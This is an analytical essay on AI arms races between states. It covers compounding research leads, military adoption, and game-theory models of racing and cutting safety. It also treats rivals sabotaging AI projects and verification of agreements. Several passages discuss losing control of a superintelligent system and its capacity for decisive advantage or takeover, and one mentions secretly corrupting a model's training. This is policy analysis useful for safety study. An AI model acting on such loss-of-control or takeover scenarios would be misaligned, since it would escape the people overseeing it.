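A lead could also compound if the leader uses its AI to speed up AI research. In November 2026 METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and attributed most of the speed-up to AI's help with research. But a rival laboratory three months behind can use AI assistants that are nearly as good as the leader's.

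Suppose the leader improves at twice the old pace and starts three months ahead. The table shows its lead one year later:

| Follower's rate of progress | Leader's lead after one year |
|---|---|
| 2 times the old pace | 3 months |
| 1.8 times | 4.2 months |
| 1.5 times | 6 months |
| The old pace | 9 months |

The lead grows quickly only if the follower gets much less help from AI than the leader does. This could easily happen if the follower lacks the chips to run thousands of automated researchers at once, so chip controls and automated research could reinforce each other. Together they are the best reason to think a lead in AI might last longer than current gaps suggest. Distillation works against a lasting lead, because the follower can train its own models on the outputs of each model the leader releases.

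Even in the first row, the leader gains something, because a three-month lead at twice the old pace represents as much progress as a six-month lead did before. Two countries could stay the same number of months apart while the practical difference between their newest models doubled.

### From the best model to the best army

An army gains from a better model only once its soldiers use it. Scharre told 80,000 Hours that the American military is five to ten years behind the frontier in adopting AI, so one lab's lead of up to a year over another "means nothing".

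That goes a little too far. If American laboratories are a year ahead and both armies take five years to field a new model, the American army's models will still be a year ahead of the Chinese army's. The lead disappears if the Chinese army needs only four years, and China is a year ahead if it needs three. The military lead depends on the difference between the two delays, which can easily exceed any gap between the laboratories when delays are this long.

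The delay is also shrinking for some uses, such as staff work. Hegseth wants the US military to get new models within 30 days. If both armies did, a three-month gap between laboratories would matter more than the delay. Weapons that soldiers must learn to trust, maintain and fight with will take longer to adopt.

In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding gives a broader reason to care about adoption. He argues that the most important inventions are general-purpose technologies, such as electricity and computers, which improve almost every industry but take decades to spread. The country that spreads them most widely gains the most, even if it didn't invent them. To do so, it needs a few brilliant inventors less than it needs many ordinary engineers who can adapt the technology to farms, factories and offices. Ding's argument differs from one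 common theory, that a country rises by dominating a new industry while profits are high.

Before the First World War, for example, Germany led the world in chemicals, but the United States became the strongest economy. Ding credits America's many mechanical engineers and the spread of machine tools from one industry to another. In the 1980s Japan seemed about to overtake the United States by dominating consumer electronics and important types of chip. It never did, which Ding attributes to American businesses making wider use of computers.

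A lead in spreading a technology can last much longer than a lead in inventing it. According to Scharre's 2021 article, Europe, China and India had similar levels of industry per person in 1790. By 1900 Europe produced 62% of the world's manufactured goods, China 6% and India less than 2%, and by 1914 Europeans occupied or controlled more than 80% of the world's land. The basic machines were not secret for most of that time. This is the best historical case for lasting superiority, but that superiority took a century to build and came from whole economies rather than a single weapon or laboratory.

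Ding and Allan Dafoe applied the theory to armed forces in *Engines of Power* (2023). They found that electricity changed many parts of war, slowly and often indirectly, and that it gave the most help to militaries that could draw on a strong electrical industry. They expect AI to do the same. If they are right, years of training technicians and improving civilian industry will achieve more than an order to make an army "AI-first" within months.

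AI could spread faster than electricity did. A factory owner had to buy motors and rearrange the building, while an officer can open a language model in a browser. GenAI.mil gained more than two million users within nine months. But many of them probably used AI to do their old jobs faster, and in Ding's theory the larger gains come when organisations change how they work. People who expect superintelligence would argue that very capable AI could plan and carry out much of that change itself. No earlier technology could do that, so the theory has no historical case that tests this claim.

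Where the United States is slow to adopt military AI, its organisation may be more to blame than its technology. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *The US AI Acceleration Plan vs China's Diffusion Model* (2026) describes adoption as the path from an experiment to "trusted, fielded use". Ruzic (2026), in *Constraint Breeds Lethality*, argues that scarcity has pushed America's adversaries towards deadlier choices than America's well-funded procurement allows. Scharre (2026) wrote in March that slow bureaucracy, slow purchasing and a military culture that resists change are holding back military AI, rather than worry about ethics. If so, cutting safety reviews removes a fairly small obstacle, and it may create a larger one if soldiers stop trusting the systems they receive.

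### What does AI need from an institution?

The political scientist Jon Lindsay doubts that AI's success in business predicts success in war. In *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus*, he points out that companies train AI on plentiful data about repeated events, such as purchases, in markets with laws and settled routines. Wars are rare, their data is confused, and enemies try to break patterns. Lindsay therefore expects armies to use AI mostly for work that resembles office work, and to need more administration to support it.

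He also distinguishes substitutes from complements. A substitute replaces something, as the car replaced the horse. Complements make the substitute useful, as roads, petrol stations and repair shops do for the car. A drone that can fly without a pilot is a substitute, but it still needs people to collect images, label them, repair the drone, update its software and decide where to send it. An army that buys the drone without these complements will get little use from it.

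Lindsay's main historical example is the Strategic Defense Initiative, Ronald Reagan's 1980s plan for an automated shield against nuclear missiles. David Parnas, a computer scientist who resigned from its advisory panel on computing, argued that nobody could write dependable software for a battle whose targets and decoys would be unknown until it started, or test the software in realistic conditions beforehand. Other military software became reliable because people repaired it in use. The armed forces flew programmers to ships by helicopter, and during the Vietnam War programmers left debugging notes on the walls of the trucks that carried the computers. The missile shield would have had to work the first time, because a war lasting 30 to 90 minutes would have left no time for such repairs.

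Ukraine's AI-guided drones now hit Russian trucks every day, so Lindsay's suggestion that military AI always remains some way off is out of date. But Ukraine's success supports his argument about institutions. Its drone crews repeat the same task thousands of times, and the country built the complements to AI during the war, such as the points system for confirmed hits and the direct contact between companies and front-line units.

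A rival can download a model or buy a guidance module, but would find it harder to copy a process in which crews report their failures, engineers act on the reports and commanders stop buying what doesn't work. An army with such a process could lose its lead in models and still fight better than its rival. The army would also learn sooner when a model that nobody can explain had started to fail.

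## Could racing leave every side less secure?

An army that learns faster than its rivals can still end up less safe, because its rivals respond to what it builds. The political scientist Robert Jervis described this security dilemma in 1978. As Scharre explains in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, another political scientist, Charles Glaser, later pointed out that making a rival less secure isn't obviously bad for a state, since a frightened rival may be less likely to attack. A state loses by arming only if its rival's response leaves it worse off than before, so arming can be the right choice even when the rival will arm too.

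The most familiar bad result of an arms race is that both states spend heavily and neither gains on the other. They can also end up fighting a worse kind of war. Scharre's example is poison gas. Germany developed it partly because it feared French work on gas, then used it in the First World War. Soldiers on both sides suffered more, and neither side gained much.

AI could have a similar effect by speeding up war. Suppose two rivals each allow their officers ten minutes to check a warning of attack. One automates its forces so that it can strike within a minute, and the other does the same to keep up. The two are again equally fast, but now neither has time to catch a false alarm. Automated trading has contributed to sudden crashes in financial markets, and regulators responded with rules that halt trading when prices move too fast, but two countries at war have no regulator to impose a halt.

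Competition may also lead militaries to skip tests, although they sometimes do this even without that pressure. The developers of the V-22 Osprey, an American aircraft with tilting rotors, ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous airflow condition. That condition later caused a crash that killed 19 people. The programme's manager blamed a funding deadline for the skipped tests.

In an article summarised by CNAS (2019), Scharre argued that the real danger for each country is that the perception of a race will make everyone rush to deploy unsafe systems, not that it will fall behind in AI. Hegseth's ranking is nearly the reverse. Both rankings are equally general, but which danger is greater depends on the system and on how the rival will respond.

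### Danzig on superiority and security

Richard Danzig, a former secretary of the US Navy, accepts that the American military has good reasons to seek better technology than its rivals. But in CNAS's *Technology Roulette* (2018) he argues that "superiority is not synonymous with security". Superior weapons may deter deliberate attacks, but they can't prevent accidents. New technology also spreads soon after its invention, often to countries that spend less on safety.

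Suppose the United States fields a system that has a 2% chance each year of causing an accident that harms Americans. If ten other countries copy it and their versions are equally dangerous to Americans, the yearly chance of at least one such accident rises to about 20% (1 − 0.98¹¹), even if the United States still has the best version.

Danzig told Breaking Defense (2018) that error is as important as malevolence, and that technologies are now so opaque that "there's a limit to our understanding". He expects that keeping a person "in the loop" will help little, because decisions will probably reach the operator too late. He would rather engineers designed systems that fail less harmfully and recover quickly. He also wants the United States to plan for accidents and to work with its opponents on reporting them.

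He concedes that nobody can reliably estimate these risks, so his argument leaves open whether superiority makes a country less secure overall. Fewer attacks might outweigh a few more accidents. But the argument does show that a government can't measure its security by its lead alone.

### Three games

Whether a state should race depends partly on how it ranks four possible outcomes. Game theorists have studied three rankings that fit the debate about AI. In the table, a higher number is better for the state, and "racing" means building AI as fast as possible and accepting some loss of safety.

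| Outcome | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt | Chicken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both states restrain themselves | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| The state races alone | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| The state restrains itself alone | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Both states race | 2 | 2 | 0 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, a state does better by racing whatever its rival does. Racing yields a payoff of 4 instead of 3 if the rival holds back, and 2 instead of 1 if the rival races. Both states therefore race and get 2 each, although each would get 3 if both held back. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) uses a similar table to set out the case for racing before arguing against it.

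The stag hunt takes its name from two hunters who can catch a stag together or a hare alone. Each would rather hunt the stag, but only if the other does too. A state in this game should hold back if its rival holds back and race if its rival races. With the numbers in the table, it should hold back if it thinks its rival is more than 50% likely to hold back.

In the game of chicken, two drivers speed towards each other, each hoping the other will swerve. In an AI race with this structure, a state should race if its rival will hold back, but hold back if its rival will race, because the worst outcome is for both to race.

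A politician who says "we must race because China is racing" is right if the race is a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt, but wrong if it is a game of chicken. The claim "we must race whatever China does" is right only in a prisoner's dilemma.

### How beliefs about accidents change the game

Suppose two governments are in the prisoner's dilemma above, and then come to believe that racing could cause a disaster that would hurt them both, such as losing control of a very powerful AI system. If one of them races, each expects to lose *a* points from a possible disaster. If both race, each expects to lose *b* points. The payoffs are now:

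- both restrain: 3
- race alone: 4 − *a*
- restrain alone: 1 − *a*
- both race: 2 − *b*

If the rival holds back, a government should hold back too when 3 > 4 − *a*, which means *a* > 1. If the rival races, it should hold back when 1 − *a* > 2 − *b*, which means *b* − *a* > 1. Different beliefs about disasters therefore produce different games:

| Expected loss if one races (*a*) | Expected loss if both race (*b*) | Game | Best choice |
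|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | Prisoner's dilemma | Race |
| 1.5 | 2 | Stag hunt | Do what the rival does |
| 0.5 | 2 | Chicken | Do the opposite of the rival |
| 1.5 | 3 | None of the three | Hold back |

A government that holds back alone would still suffer from a disaster its rival caused. Holding back removes only the extra risk that its own racing would add, so fear of a shared disaster is often not enough to make it stop first.

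If accidents hurt only the government that races, and it loses more than one point from them, it should hold back regardless of what its rival does. Many failures of ordinary military AI are closer to this kind of accident. For example, if an army fields drones that miss their targets, its own troops suffer and the enemy benefits.

The two governments may also disagree, and one optimistic government is enough to start a race that the other would have avoided. If Washington's beliefs match the second row and Beijing's match the first, Beijing will race regardless, and Washington should race too if it knows this.

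### How costly must a loss of control be?

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) presents a more detailed model of two states trying to develop superintelligence. Each can race, with a 15% chance of catastrophe if it wins, or pause to make its system safe, which slows it down but removes the risk. The model measures the harm from a catastrophe relative to the benefit of winning safely, so a harm of 2 is twice that benefit.

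For two evenly matched states, the model's formulas give these thresholds:

| What the winner gains | Uncertainty about who would win | Cost above which a state should pause if its rival pauses | Cost above which it should pause even if its rival races |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | Low | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Everything | Moderate | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| 70% of everything | Low | 0.8 | 5.9 |

In the first row, both states race if they put the cost below 1.6. Between 1.6 and 8.9 they are in a stag hunt, where each does best to pause if the other pauses and to race if the other races. Above 8.9, each should pause even if the other races. Pausing is easier to justify when the winner gains less or the result is harder to predict.

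A state's loss from human extinction would presumably be far more than nine times what it could gain by winning. A government that accepted the 15% figure and reasoned this way would therefore pause even if its rival didn't. Governments that want to race probably think the risk is much lower, or don't reason this way.

The model makes pausing look better than it may be. In the model, a state that pauses keeps working and can still win, and its extra safety work always succeeds. A real moratorium would guarantee neither. The 15% is also an estimate from surveys of AI researchers, who disagree widely. When the states in the model are unequal, the leader sometimes pauses while the laggard races, because the laggard sees a chance to overtake.

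Roussel and colleagues think governments are becoming more worried, citing the expert warnings, opinion polls, safety summits and safety institutes that have appeared since 2023. But Trump's replacement of Biden's memorandum on AI suggests that this worry can also fade.

### Why teams cut safety to finish first

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled how far competing teams would cut safety to be the first to build a transformative AI. Each team receives a random capability between 0 and *μ*, then chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus *s*, and the team with the highest score finishes first. The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

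A successful AI is worth 1 to the team that builds it, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A team gets 1 − *e* if a rival succeeds, where *e* is the enmity between them. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. If one of *n* teams cuts its safety level by a tiny amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*. Winning instead of losing is worth *se* to it, so it gains *εse*/*μ*. But it would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*, and in those cases it has added *ε* to the risk of disaster, which costs it *ε*/*n*. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost:

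*se*/*μ* = 1/*n*, so *s* = *μ*/(*en*)

(If this comes to more than 1, every team chooses complete safety.) With two teams, full enmity and *μ* = 1, each chooses a safety level of 0.5, and the race has a 50% chance of ending in disaster. The formulas for teams that know more give the rest of this table, which also uses *μ* = 1:

| Number of teams and enmity | Teams know nobody's capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows everyone's |
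|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, *e* = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Five teams, *e* = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

In these cases, adding teams raises the risk of disaster and reducing enmity lowers it. Armstrong and colleagues were more surprised to find that knowledge can be harmful. When everyone's capability is public and enmity is at its maximum, a leader who is 0.3 ahead chooses a safety level of only 0.3. The second team could then overtake it only by dropping all precautions, which would guarantee a disaster. The smaller the lead, the less safety the leader chooses. A leader who didn't know how close its rival was might be more careful.

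The risk also depends on how much a team gains by cutting corners. If *μ* doubles, so that skill matters more than haste, the risks in the first row fall to 0%, 33% and 42%.

These percentages follow from invented numbers and a simple rule that safety always slows a team down, so they aren't forecasts. That rule fits superintelligence better than most weapons, because an army that skips tests may get a drone that doesn't work and gain no advantage. The result about knowledge also depends on the model. In a later model, making capabilities public is usually safer than leaving each state to know only its own, because rivals may learn that they are far apart and compete less hard.

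Stafford, Trager and Dafoe's *Safety Not Guaranteed* models states that can wait to use a technology until they understand it better. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the laggard is far behind, the laggard uses a risky technology only if it catches up. But a very hostile laggard that is fairly close to the leader will cut corners on safety for a chance to win, so the risk to both falls if it catches up. A government that uses chip controls to slow a capable and hostile rival may therefore also give it a reason to cut corners.

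The three also found that making a technology safer can increase the total risk, because a state may start using it while it is still more dangerous than the alternative. Suppose a state will use a powerful new system only if the chance of disaster is below 20%, and otherwise uses an older one with a 5% chance. If engineers reduce the new system's risk from 25% to 15%, the state switches to it, and the chance of disaster rises from 5% to 15%. Reducing the risk to 3% would have made everyone safer.

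### *The Manhattan Trap*

Katzke and Futerman's *The Manhattan Trap* argues that a race to superintelligence is self-defeating. It accepts the racers' assumption that superintelligence would bring a decisive strategic advantage, and examines what else would follow from it.

A rival might then attack the project before it was finished, or steal its results. Theft would end the leader's advantage, but good security against theft would make an attack more likely.

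An AI system that could defeat every army on Earth would also be extremely dangerous if its makers lost control of it. It would probably have to improve very quickly to gain such a lead before others could respond, which would leave engineers little time to find new ways of controlling it.

If the makers did keep control of their AI, they would have power over their own country as well as its enemies. An American project meant to protect democracy from China could leave a company or a few officials strong enough to overthrow democracy in the United States.

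Katzke and Futerman conclude that the two countries are in a stag hunt, which they call a trust dilemma. In their example, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these numbers, a state should hold back if it thinks the probability *q* that its rival will hold back is greater than 1/9, or about 11% (10*q* > 2*q* + 1 − *q*).

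The best criticism of the argument is that a government could accept every step and still race, because it trusts its own engineers more than it trusts its rival. Katzke and Futerman give an example themselves. Suppose Washington sees a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence. If it doesn't, it sees a 20% chance that China will build it, which it considers as bad as losing control. Washington should then build it. To change this decision, an agreement would have to lower Washington's estimate of the chance that China builds superintelligence from 20% to less than 10%. The argument therefore depends on whether each country can check what the other is doing.

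Governments may also give too little weight to the danger to democracy, because some of the people deciding whether to race would hold the new power.

Leopold Aschenbrenner argues that a large lead would make America safer, because it could use part of the lead to make its AI safe. Katzke and Futerman reply that a rival would leave the American project alone only if it didn't understand what superintelligence could do, didn't know how far the project had got, or expected to win the race itself. If the rival didn't understand superintelligence, there would be no reason to race. Hiding the project's progress would require improbable secrecy. If the rival expected to win, the race would be close, and America would have no lead to use for safety.

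### Would rivals sabotage a bid for dominance?

Four years after his commission urged America to adopt AI quickly, Eric Schmidt co-wrote a warning against trying to dominate other countries with it. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that if any state tried to use AI to gain a monopoly on power, its rivals would sabotage the project. They might secretly corrupt a model's training or bomb the data centres. Rivals would have reason to do this whether they expected the project to succeed or feared that its makers would lose control of the AI.

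*Superintelligence Strategy* argues that if one state tried to dominate the others through AI, its rivals would sabotage its projects. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction that is supposed to prevent nuclear war, and says that it already describes the position of the AI powers. To keep it stable, the paper recommends that states make clear in advance how they would respond to a threatening project, place data centres far from cities and let rivals see something of what happens inside them. It also recommends that America keep competing, including by building AI-enabled weapons and domestic chip factories.

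The historical examples give the theory little support. Bertrand Russell proposed a preventive nuclear attack on the Soviet Union, and American officials in the early 1960s seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme. In both cases nobody attacked, and the rival got the bomb.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* gives several reasons to expect the same with AI. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until it exists. Cyberattacks might not stop a large project. Bombing data centres in America or China would mean attacking a nuclear power over something that looked harmless. But the paper notes that the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and that a government might take the same risk if it could see a rival's AI rapidly improving itself.

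A rival might also act too late. Suppose it thinks an attack has a 50% chance of stopping the leader's project and a 10% chance of starting a nuclear war, and it considers nuclear war as bad as being dominated. It should attack only if it thinks the project has more than a 20% chance of succeeding (0.10 ÷ 0.50). By the time the evidence was that strong, the leader might already have moved copies of its model elsewhere.

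Nuclear deterrence works partly because a missile attack is obvious. A dangerous AI project could look like an ordinary commercial one, so a state might miss a real bid for dominance or attack a harmless company. The threat of sabotage could make leaders more cautious and still be too unreliable to keep the peace. It could also worsen a crisis if each side suspected the other of causing every failure in its data centres.

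### What if the rival won't hold back?

The most common objection to restraint is that China would carry on. After thousands of people called for a ban on superintelligence in October 2025, the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, replied that stopping would give China an enormous advantage. As Roussel and colleagues recount, the institute noted that the head of the Chinese company Alibaba had announced more than $53 billion in investments and a plan to build superintelligence.

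This objection is correct if the race is a prisoner's dilemma. If it is a stag hunt, the objection is correct only if China is likely enough to race. One company's plans are weak evidence of what the Chinese government will do, and the government doesn't appear to have organised a race to superintelligence so far. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that racing may be justified against an opponent who is certain to race, but they point out that a country can influence its opponent's choice. If America races because it expects China to, China has more reason to race.

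Advocates of racing also question whether going slower would make AI safer. Researchers need powerful AI systems to study, and they increasingly use AI for safety research, so slower progress in AI could mean slower progress in controlling it. This is a fair objection to theoretical models that assume AI gets safer simply as time passes. But it supports building advanced systems to study them, and doesn't justify putting them in charge of weapons before the research is done.

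The objection is weakest for ordinary military AI. If China fields targeting software that often mistakes lorries for missile launchers, America doesn't become safer by fielding software with the same fault. It needs a good defence against Chinese weapons and may need to build its own quickly, but it can match China's speed without accepting the same errors.

### Can states check each other's AI?

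*The Manhattan Trap* presents an optimistic view of diplomatic verification, which means checking that a state is keeping its promises. A superintelligence project would need enormous numbers of chips and a great deal of electricity, both hard to hide. According to the paper, such a project would probably look quite different from civilian AI and be separate from the rest of the economy, so inspectors could look for it without learning much else.

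In *The GPT Dilemma*, Hickey (2024) gives reasons to doubt that inspections of military AI would work. Inspection is hardest when a technology's military and civilian uses look alike and it is found throughout both sectors, and general-purpose AI models have both features. A data centre that models the climate can also simulate a war, and a model that helps doctors diagnose patients could help medics decide whom to treat on a battlefield. An inspection thorough enough to distinguish military from civilian use could also expose military secrets.

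Hickey seems closer to the truth about today's AI, because the Pentagon already uses commercial models on its secret networks. But states could still count large data centres and track advanced chips, and he considers computing power the most promising AI input to monitor. Monitoring it would become less useful if better algorithms let developers build dangerous systems with ordinary hardware, as *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* predicts for the long run.

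Even imperfect verification can deter cheating. Suppose two states face the prisoner's dilemma payoffs every year and promise to hold back. A state that secretly races for one year gets 4 points instead of 3. If its rival finds out, both race for the next five years and get 2 points a year instead of 3, so the cheater loses five points. Cheating therefore lowers a state's expected total if the chance of detection is above 20% (1 ÷ 5).

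But this calculation holds only if the rival can still punish the cheat afterwards. If one year of secret work gave the cheat a decisive strategic advantage, the rival could not impose five years of punishment. Agreements on drones or targeting software can therefore tolerate far more cheating than an agreement on superintelligence could.

States can sometimes avoid the problem by choosing a rule that is easier to check. Hickey draws lessons from the 1987 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union gave up a whole class of ground-launched missiles, both nuclear and conventional. Inspectors could look for the missiles without judging what each one was for. Similarly, a limit on a type of armed drone would be easier to check than a limit on the software inside it.

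*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) proposes an agreement that would need less enforcement. The leader shares some of its technology in exchange for the laggard giving up the dangerous kind. Each side has a reason to keep its promise; the laggard, for example, would lose the shared technology if it cheated. But when the rewards for being first are high, such a deal can prevent a race only if the gap between the two sides is neither too small nor too large.

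### What have governments agreed?

In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The statement provides no way to verify compliance, but it may not need much verification, because neither country wants software to start a nuclear war by mistake. Each therefore has reason to keep people in control even if the other does not.

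Other countries may see this differently. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* cites the Soviet Union's "dead hand", a system for retaliating after an attack, as a precedent for automation, and suggests that weaker states might want something similar. A government that fears losing its leaders in a first strike has a reason to let a machine respond. Even under the 2024 statement, a person could make the final decision based on a false warning from an AI system.

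Wider agreements have had less support from the great powers. In February 2026, 35 of the 85 countries at a summit on responsible military AI in A Coruña, Spain, signed a non-binding declaration on matters such as human responsibility, testing and training. Britain, France, Germany and Ukraine signed it, but the United States and China did not. The United States had endorsed a similar document in Seoul in 2024.

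Peter Quaranto writes for Notre Dame's Kroc Institute that more than 120 countries support a treaty to ban some autonomous weapons and regulate others. The United States and a few other powerful countries oppose discussing one, calling it premature or unnecessary. A treaty without them could still influence what other armies buy, but it would not restrain the main competitors. Quaranto suggests that countries unwilling to sign a treaty could begin with voluntary safeguards, alone or in pairs.

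### Which restraints pay even if taken alone?

A country can reduce the risks from its own AI systems without an agreement with its rivals. It can test a targeting system on fresh images before using it, keep crews who can work without it, and limit which networks an AI agent can reach. These precautions take time and money, so they aren't worth taking for every system, but they are no less useful when a rival refuses to take them. If anything, a country with a careless rival has more reason to plan for accidents, as Danzig recommends.

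Protecting the weights of advanced models is worthwhile even without an agreement, because stealing them could erase a lead in hours. Good security might provoke an attack, but mainly against projects that seem close to producing superintelligence.

A country can make itself safer by helping a rival keep control of dangerous technology. During the Cold War, the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that make it harder to use a nuclear weapon without authorisation. America was safer if a rogue Soviet officer couldn't launch a missile. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* argues that states should likewise share methods for controlling AI, because no country benefits if a rival loses control of a superintelligence.

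Sharing such methods is riskier than sharing a lock, because a method that makes a model obey its operators could also make it a better weapon. Even a small gain in safety could lead a rival to use a system it would otherwise have avoided. It is probably safest to share what helps a rival notice danger without making its systems more capable, such as accident reports and tests that reveal when a model is hiding something.
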